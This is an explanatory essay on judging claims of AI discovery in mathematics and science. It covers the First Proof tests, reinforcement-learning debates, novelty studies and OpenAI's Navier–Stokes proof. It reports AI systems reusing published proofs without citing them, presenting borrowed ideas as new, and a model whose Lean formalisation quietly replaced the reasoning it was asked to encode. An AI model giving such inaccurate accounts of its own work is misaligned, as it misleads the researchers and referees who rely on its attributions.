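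However, the effect is fairly small. A model fine-tuned on data in which no combination appeared exactly once still found over a fifth of the formulas, so the once-seen share can't be the only limit. The experiment also counted combinations of elements in a small fine-tuning set, whereas the theory concerns individual statements in all of a model's training data. The task was also narrow, because the model was given the elements to use, and with that information alone it found 13.9% of the formulas in 16 attempts.

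Some of the test formulas may have appeared in print before they entered the database. The original models assigned lower probability to the test materials than to the training ones, which is some evidence that they had not. If the formulas were absent from the training data, the models produced correct answers that were new to their corpus, and the third premise is false as it stands. The models were also wrong far more often than they were right. On other materials from the 2024 database that the team had held back, discoveries and falsehoods increased together.

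### *The Novelty Horizon*

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that a language model can't reliably do a task that requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the model didn't pick up as correlations in text, or concerns things that first became known after the training cutoff.

They tested this on a short circuit fitted with diodes, which keep the voltage from rising in proportion to the current. A model they describe as GPT-5.2 class wrote two programs to generate fake measurements, the first from a few nominal values and the second from a full description of the procedure. They then compared the results with real measurements. In the first program's data, voltage, current and resistance agreed with Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error. In the real data the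 mismatch was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, because each instrument has its own noise. The second program put all its data in the wrong voltage range and produced extreme outliers. Asking the model for numbers directly, without a program, also failed.

These failures are a good reason not to accept a model's numbers as measurements, but they are weak evidence that a model cannot go beyond its training data. The first program calculated one quantity from the others when it should have added separate noise to each reading. Adding noise is standard practice in simulation, so the model's training data almost certainly described it. Failing to use something in that data doesn't show that a model can't go beyond it. The experiment also covered only one circuit and one class of model, and nobody asked the model for a new conclusion about the circuit.

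The conditions also have problems. If Balestriero and colleagues are right, the first one puts nearly every new photograph beyond the horizon, including those that classifiers label correctly. The formulas in the materials experiment met the third condition, and the models found more than a quarter of them in 16 attempts. Kimuya and colleagues could fairly answer that this isn't reliable performance. But they also say that anyone who claims a future model has crossed the horizon must show that its design has changed in one of the ways they list, and they don't accept better test scores on tasks inside the hull as evidence. This makes their argument very hard to refute by experiment.

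One change they list is connecting the model to a physics simulator, after which they say it is no longer purely a language model. Their thesis is therefore about a model working alone, and in many current systems the model does not work alone.

### What search and a verifier change

If *k* independent attempts each have probability *p* of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance that 10,000 attempts include at least one right answer is about 99.995%, and they include ten on average. But an attempt picked at random still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so a verifier is needed to find a right one.

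The verifier has to be strict, or the bad answers it wrongly accepts could outnumber the ten good ones. The attempts also have to differ, because a model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from more attempts. If the model solves a problem only once in a billion attempts, a search of 10,000 attempts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so hard problems need a search that improves as it goes.

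AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, improved by learning from its own games. It began with the rules of chess and a neural network that chose moves at random. A search looked ahead from each position and found somewhat better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win, which made the next search stronger, and repeated this over millions of games. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. It had never seen a human game, so it was not limited by the quality of human play, and the games it trained on got better as it improved.

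AlphaZero's discoveries in chess can count as new even though the rules already determine the best moves, just as mathematicians count a theorem as new even though the axioms determine it. A sceptic would do better to object that few sciences have a complete set of rules that lets a program practise millions of times at almost no cost.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to a language model in 2023, in a system called FunSearch. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three values in each dimension, so that no three points are in a line. The researchers wrote most of a program for building such a set and had the model write the part that decides which point to try next. A second program ran each version, discarded the ones that didn't work and scored the rest by the size of the set. The best versions then went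 into the prompt for later attempts. The model's weights never changed, but the improving examples changed what it was likely to write. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended this to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

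These results refute the third premise for a model combined with a verifier, at least for problems of this kind. In each case people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, and the score gave partial credit. A set of 480 points scores higher than one of 400, so the score showed when the search was getting closer. There may be no similar way to measure how close a wrong theory of a disease is to the right one.

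### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Unlike FunSearch, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model's weights, using automatic checks of its output. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it do more often what the original "base" model already did rarely. If the second view is right, the base model's training data would still limit what the model can do.

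Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what it can do at all. An invented example with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

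| | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After training, 1 attempt | After training, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1% | 92% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 1% | 92% | 25% | 50% |

Training has made this model 25 times as reliable on a first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in open models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

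A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model was already reasonably likely to produce the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, and that imitating a stronger model can raise this limit while current reinforcement learning does not.

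Several replies followed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers got results more favourable to reinforcement learning using measures that also assess the reasoning. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia described training a small model for much longer than usual. The model succeeded on some tasks that its base model had failed at every attempt.

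Cai and colleagues also explain why the standard method struggles with hard problems. It rewards each attempt according to how much better it did than the average of its group. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. In their experiments with five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Then, in each of three rounds, they added a teacher's worked solutions for 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability and trained again. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. This shows that training can move the limit, but the teacher supplied the missing ideas, so the result fits what Yue and colleagues had said about imitation.

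Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question the use of pass@256 as a measure. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training, and that is its true success rate, it is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied and so make it fail on other problems. In their main experiment, continuing from the fifth pass through the training problems to the twentieth raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fall in overall pass@256 can therefore hide real gains on individual problems.

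Chen and colleagues found that training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Part of this could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Their second test gives stronger evidence. They trained only on problems that the model was currently failing at every attempt, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This seems to conflict with the finding that such problems teach a model nothing. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues count a wrong answer as −1, which pushes the model away from what it has just tried even when every attempt fails.

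The latest papers don't agree either, although they may be describing different cases. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are right about different subjects. In their account, a trained network tends to keep relying on what it learned first, so it improves mainly on problems it already handles well. Training on hard problems does extend its abilities, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. In mathematics and programming, where base models are already strong, the forgetting can hide the gains. The gains show on unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little to forget. The researchers demonstrated part of this by training small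 networks to recognise handwritten digits, some of which were rare in the first stage of training. Practice on the rare digits at first increased the range of digits the network could get right, then reduced it as the network forgot the common ones.

So when the standard method is used to train fairly small models in mathematics, it mostly makes them succeed more often at problems they could already solve occasionally. Longer or better-targeted training can do more. Yue, Cai, Chen and their respective colleagues all used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so their results may not hold for the largest systems of late 2026.

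Even the sceptical finding limits discovery less than it seems to. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 20-step argument right one time in ten. If the steps are independent, it will complete the argument once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the argument 12% of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but asking it repeatedly would not in practice have produced the whole argument. However, if one step needs an idea that the base model would almost never produce, getting better at the other 19 won't help.

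## How to tell a new result from a retrieved one

GPT-5 found papers in which people had already solved ten of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven more. He described the ten as open for decades, and his post sounded as if GPT-5 had proved ten new theorems.

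The misunderstanding came from the word "open". The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks which are open. The Decoder reported Bloom's reply that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The ten solutions already existed, but Bloom hadn't known about them. The phrase "found solutions" added to the confusion because it can mean either proving a theorem or finding an existing proof. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

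GPT-5's search was still useful, because papers on such problems can be scattered and use inconsistent terms, and it found some that Bloom had missed. But checking the mathematics would not have exposed the false claim, since a proof can be correct and already published. This case was easy because GPT-5 had pointed to existing papers. When a model presents an argument as its own, someone has to find out whether there is a source at all.

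Anyone assessing a claim of AI discovery therefore has to answer five questions: whether the result is correct, whether anyone had already found it, whether the system could have seen it or a close hint of it, how much people contributed, and whether the result matters. Evidence on one question is usually of little help with the others.

### Is it correct?

Lean can check a formal proof with little effort, but specialists have to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes two recurring errors by AI systems that make this reading slow. They cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, and they make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

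First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, shows how much work careful checking takes. In June 2026 it brought 30 specialists together to grade 39 AI-written solutions to ten problems, with at least two reading each solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. In one, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a theorem as though it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. Ruling out the exceptions was the central difficulty of the problem, and a non-specialist would have had trouble spotting the error. In another, the same model needed to prove a theorem and cited an earlier paper for essentially the same result, which that paper does not contain.

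Specialists don't always agree either. One solution relied on a claim that its referees thought was probably true but could not find in the literature. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the organisers rejected it.

Having another language model do the grading is much cheaper. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a system called Ansatz, whose results a second model compared with the published answers. The paper calls these grades comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs. Such a grader can catch a wrong answer but may pass a right answer with a flawed proof, and it is no help with unsolved problems.

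### Had anyone already found it?

A literature search now takes little effort, because models can do much of it. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a result is new, since an earlier author may have described the same idea in other words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how often AI-written research ideas restate earlier work in this way.

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 specialists in language technology to examine 50 AI-written research documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals written for the study by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on topics the specialists knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do. Gupta and Pruthi told the specialists to assume each document was plagiarised and to look for the source. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers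 step by step, and a 4 meant a significant part of it combined two or three earlier works.

The specialists gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who had written the source papers. They could not reach some of these researchers, and others thought the overlap was smaller, which left 12 documents, or 24%, with a confirmed score of 4 or 5. One of the 12 proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating how sure a model is of its answers. A 2023 paper had described the same thing under the name "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the proposal matched that paper too.

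That proposal came from an earlier study in which specialists rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones. Those specialists didn't notice the proposal's source. They were judging how novel an idea seemed, while Gupta and Pruthi's specialists were trying to show that it wasn't novel. A panel's impression that an idea is original is therefore poor evidence unless its members have looked hard for earlier versions.

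In one test, software often failed to find the source of a disguised idea, though it usually recognised the copying when given both texts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both recognised the copying about 89% of the time when shown a proposal beside its source. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded 68.5% of the time and Claude 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals they were tested on.

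The study has weaknesses. People who expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered a score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't have anyone search human-written proposals in the same way, so the 24% doesn't show that models borrow more than people do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the rate may be quite different for current models.

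### Could the system have seen it?

Even if a result is unpublished, the model may have seen most of the argument for it. Researchers call a test contaminated when its answers, or close hints of them, are in the training data or in tools the model can use.

The direct way to check whether a result was already in a model's training data is to search that data. IBM publishes the training data for its Granite models, and the Allen Institute for AI does the same for its OLMo models. The institute also offers a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's output and its training data, though such a search can miss a reworded proof. The developers of the leading commercial models keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it.

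Mossel argues that this secrecy makes it unscientific, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, to claim that a model reasoned its way to a result. Popper held that evidence must be able to refute a scientific claim, and outsiders can't look for that evidence without the data. The claim that the model plagiarised is just as hard to refute. A missing citation doesn't settle the matter, because a model keeps no record of which documents a passage came from. It can reproduce someone's argument without naming them, and it may invent references if a user asks for them.

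A sealed problem, whose solution has never left its author's files, avoids part of this difficulty because the model can't have copied the solution. A cutoff test, which asks a model trained only on data from before some date to reach a later discovery, has a similar aim. Solving a sealed problem produces a conclusion that is new to the corpus but not to the world, like the one about compound K when the agronomist's note was in a company's private files.

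### The First Proof tests

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems online with encrypted answers. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem, and they came from fields as different as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each problem had come up in the research of one of the team, who had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians gave everyone a week to try the problems and released the answers on 13 February. AI systems were allowed to search the internet.

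Sealed problems are scarce, because a mathematician may produce only a few suitable ones a year and nobody can reuse them after the answers are published. They can also leak during preparation. The team tried about 20 candidates on commercial models, partly to check that the models didn't find an existing answer, but this gave the problems to the companies that run the models. Even with data sharing turned off, Google kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

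In the team's own tests, the best public models proved two of the ten lemmas. During the week, amateurs and mathematicians who connected several models solved only one more. According to Howlett, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had at one point put his company's total at six, but that mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of those proofs.

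Each company's system solved problems that the other's could not. Howlett counts as many as eight solved at least in part, while Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences counts "at least six". The counts differ partly because no one formally graded the proofs. Mathematicians discussed them on a message board and found some nearly impossible to check. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

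For the next two batches, the organisers ran the systems themselves with no human input. Specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Some entries were single models, and others were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check their work.

| System | Solved in June 2026 | Solved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness that mainly uses OpenAI models | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
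| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| UCLA Moonshot, an academic harness | 5 of 10 | Not entered |
| Momus, a Princeton harness | 1 of 10 | Not entered |
| MerLean, an academic harness | Not entered | 4 of 10 |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness | Not entered | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize, a harness for the open model Kimi K3 | Not entered | 0 of 10 |

In June, a technical failure kept ProofCouncil from answering a problem it would plausibly have solved. In October, when wrong answers lost points, Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. First Proof (2026) reported in a press release that the October run cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems.

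One of the June problems shows that AI systems can draw on published work even when the answer has been kept secret. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, had worked on and off for about four years to find how short a paper Möbius band, a strip with a half twist and its ends joined, can be for its width. For First Proof, he restated the problem for a different class of surfaces so that his published theorem could not be applied directly. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Some copied his terms and the letters he used as labels, and two never cited his paper. The referees passed all three solutions because the mathematics was correct, but they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. Adapting the proof took some inference. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could do it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know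 it might need years.

A problem about a randomly disturbed equation gave better evidence of original reasoning. Its three contributors took four to five weeks to prove that the equation has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved this by a different method for $313, and also proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. It can't have been copied from the contributors' proof, which was unpublished, but its main technical tool was already in the literature.

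A third problem tested the kind of connection that Swanson looked for. The task was to determine when a weighted sum of biased coin flips is likely enough to reach its average. The contributors' main idea was to connect this with an almost 40-year-old conjecture about sums of numbers, and none of the four systems made that connection. ProofCouncil still passed because it found correct partial results by another method. The referees thought one of these results was new.

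These scores are imprecise. Even if the ten problems were a random sample, a score of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The sample wasn't random, because the organisers used earlier models to help choose the problems in the first two batches. Those models had failed on all ten June problems, so the June scores may understate how often the systems would solve an ordinary lemma. The test also can't show whether AI is better or worse than mathematicians, because it includes only problems that mathematicians had already solved, which automatically makes the human score 100%.

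### How much did people contribute?

The rules of the February test barred people from supplying mathematical ideas, but nobody could verify that the rules were followed. Google said there had been no human intervention. OpenAI said that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. Choosing the best attempt can be a large contribution, because the person choosing does the verifier's work.

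Outside such tests, readers mostly depend on what researchers choose to disclose. The mathematicians and historians behind the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, want disclosure to be normal practice, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) discloses a division of labour that a headline crediting AI with the theorem would hide. Its author credits GPT-6 Astra with the whole proof of one proposition, including the statement of a lemma that the proof needed. But the author had already found a lower bound that was essential for thinking of the main theorem. When the author asked Astra for bounds of this kind, it did not come up with this one, though it could prove it once it had the statement.

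Another way to measure the human contribution is to run the system with and without help. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Pharos, a harness that found a new algebraic proof of a known result in geometry. It took 19 hours and 57 minutes with no human intervention, and 11 hours and 38 minutes to find the same proof when experts gave it hints at the start. The hints were therefore not necessary, but they may not explain the eight-hour difference, because two runs of the same system might differ by that much by chance.

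Mossel wants researchers to publish the full transcript, but he notes that one conversation may not be enough, because many models carry summaries from earlier chats into later ones. Companies also update their models, so even the original researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. And a transcript of a success leaves out the failures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures. Mossel adds that anyone who claims AI accelerated research should compare the results with what the same people could have done in the same time without it.

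He proposes that anyone who credits a model with a discovery should publish four things: the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the complete transcript. He considers the data the most important and the transcript the easiest to provide. This would make many disputes much easier to settle, but the leading companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish the first three. First Proof shows that outsiders can learn a good deal without them, as long as they control the problems and run the systems. That approach works for lemmas but not for discoveries that companies announce after the fact.

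Even when a system works alone, people may have done much of the work before it starts. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the research behind a June problem about lattices that they contributed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem for $11, but it was given a precise statement and the information that it was true, while Greene and McCoy had first had to find out what they could prove.

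### Does it matter?

Specialists can judge whether a result is important, though their judgments depend on taste. Another test is whether others use the result, but that can take years to find out. First Proof mostly does not assess importance, and its organisers say that many of the February lemmas would not merit publication on their own.

The RAND commentary of June 2025 predicted that such judgments would leave AI discovery in a "messy middle ground", where some experts would call a model's work groundbreaking, others would dismiss it as obvious or unimportant, and nobody could say afterwards how much credit the model deserved. Its author thought early success was most likely in pure mathematics, but doubted that an indisputable case would come soon.

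The prediction has held up better for credit and importance than for correctness. By October 2026, referees who didn't know which system they were grading had accepted AI proofs of all ten problems in a batch, which is strong evidence that models can produce correct research mathematics without copying it. Experts still disagree about how much of a result to credit to the model, and the Navier–Stokes result has caused a separate dispute. Attribution also remains a problem, since the October referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

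The RAND author's standard was a new conceptual idea that would make a person say "I get it now" and then build on it. The June referees' comments on the lattice problem suggest how a correct proof can fall short of this. All three found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution correct and complete. It followed the same general strategy as Greene and McCoy's proof, but one referee described it as having "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

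## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 as a test case

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Unlike the First Proof problems, whose authors already had answers, this one had no known solution. The claim is harder to assess than a First Proof score because OpenAI chose the problem, outsiders cannot use the system, and two mathematicians working on closely related problems had kept their drafts in one of OpenAI's products.

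### Four official versions of the problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly, or whether it can develop a "blowup", or singularity, in which the speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing a real fluid.

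A much simpler equation shows how a smooth start can end in a blowup. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *x*², it equals 1/(1 − *t*) at time *t* and becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Fluids have a similar feedback because a moving fluid carries its own motion with it. But viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, smooths out differences in speed. Limited energy doesn't rule out a blowup. If a swirl shrinks to half its size in every direction each time its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and its energy to a half, so it can speed up without limit.

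Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton University, wrote the official statement of the problem. It has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough:

| Version | Where the fluid is | What the solver must prove | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Endless space | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever | None |
| B | Space that repeats in every direction, like a tiled pattern | The same as A | None |
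| C | Endless space | For at least one smooth start and one smooth force, no flow stays smooth forever | Allowed |
| D | Repeating space | The same as C | Allowed |

The rules about force make both statements easier to prove. A proof of A, that flows stay smooth, only has to cover fluids with no external force acting on them, while a proof of C, that a flow can break down, may use whatever force helps. C is therefore not the exact opposite of A, and they could both be true if a fluid always stays smooth without an external force but can break down with one.

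The force in C and D has to be smooth, or the problem would be trivial. The equations can be rearranged to give the force that any chosen flow would need:

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*Δ*u*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *ν* its viscosity. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force *f* needed to produce it, but usually *f* becomes infinite too, so the blowup is simply forced on the fluid. The hard part is finding a flow for which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

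OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow whose speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches thin as its core shrinks and speeds up. OpenAI claims to have proved versions C and D of the prize problem. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a preprint from the same month, notes that this left open versions A and B, which have no external force.

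### How OpenAI says its agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all those still open, along with a few other hard questions. They gave versions A and B of Navier–Stokes to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

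The researchers also set some problems they expected to be easier. One was whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found a blowup, which surprised the researchers. They then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available.

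The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had received insights this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

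The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word). The proof is 166 pages long, so probably about one token in a million ended up in it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

### What the Lean file proves

If Lean's kernel accepts the file, and its final theorem correctly states version C or D, then that version is true. But in October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean has not checked the paper's 166 pages, even though OpenAI published the file as a formalisation of the paper's results.

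They began with the school-level result that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof, so the theorem passed although the argument they had supplied was wrong. A model that keeps revising until Lean accepts its code can repair or replace the original reasoning, and Lean's check doesn't detect the change.

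Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in the Navier–Stokes proof, partly by asking Astra to look for them. The first is in a lemma that limits how sharply one function can vary, given how sharply another does. To control the first *m* derivatives of one function, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the other, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5. Lean has therefore not confirmed the paper's stronger bound. This doesn't threaten the theorem, because the functions are smooth enough to have the extra derivative and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound.

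The second difference is in the argument. A proof of blowup has to rule out another solution that has the same starting conditions and force but stays smooth. To do this, the paper and the Lean file both bound the effect of pressure on the difference between two supposed solutions. They use different inequalities and reach different bounds, and the Lean bound includes an extra term for how sharply the velocity difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean one.

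They say the Lean file does not guarantee that the written proof is right, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the proof is wrong. They also expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's Euler proof, but have examined it only briefly so far. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, some of the mathematics that Lean verified may come from Astra's 17 hours of formalisation rather than from the agents that found the original argument.

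Outside opinion has favoured the proof from the start. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In late September, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they believed the proof was technically correct.

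The Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been in a qualifying publication for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI's proof could therefore not win the prize before September 2028, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim it. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported in early December, citing the BBC, that people had not yet verified the result as confidently as a more recent AI-assisted proof. The theorem is very probably true, but the written argument for it is less certain to be correct.

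### The mathematicians who opened the route

The strategy was not new. For most of the past decade, mathematicians looking for a blowup had followed Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who used a computer in 2013 to simulate a fluid without viscosity in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. In this approach, researchers find an approximate blowup numerically and then prove that a true one lies close to it. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University in Madrid, instead used analysis alone in his 2021 dissertation, working with his adviser, Diego Córdoba, and they allowed an outside force to act on the fluid.

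Quanta Magazine describes their construction as an "infinite cascade" of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution driven by a smooth force, and together the layers produce a singularity. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 the pair had a blowup of this kind for a version of the Euler equations, with a force too rough for Fefferman's conditions. The remaining task was to build a cascade whose combined force stays smooth and, for the prize problem, to make it work despite viscosity.

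Two groups then used AI to build on this work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent much of a year on the approach in a private collaboration, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They published it with two related results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story.

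The cached internet that OpenAI's agents could read probably included the Spanish pair's papers. Using them would have been ordinary research, provided OpenAI gave credit. But the agents can't be said to have invented the idea of building a singularity from forced layers, because it was already in print.

### The dispute over the drafts

Buckmaster was concerned about the unpublished drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI had heard of their progress before it began its own effort. Hardly anyone else was trying to reach the prize through a smooth external force, so he was alarmed to hear that OpenAI had succeeded by that route within days. He asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions and said he had received no answer. He also said he was not accusing anyone and didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data.

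OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and says it later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. But it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication, and says that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no outside force. In its September announcement, OpenAI said that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Hindustan Times reported in November that an internal investigation by OpenAI had since ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, even as training data.

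That finding goes further than the September statement and answers the question Buckmaster said he had asked. But it comes from the company whose conduct is in dispute, and outsiders can't check it without access to the training data and records.

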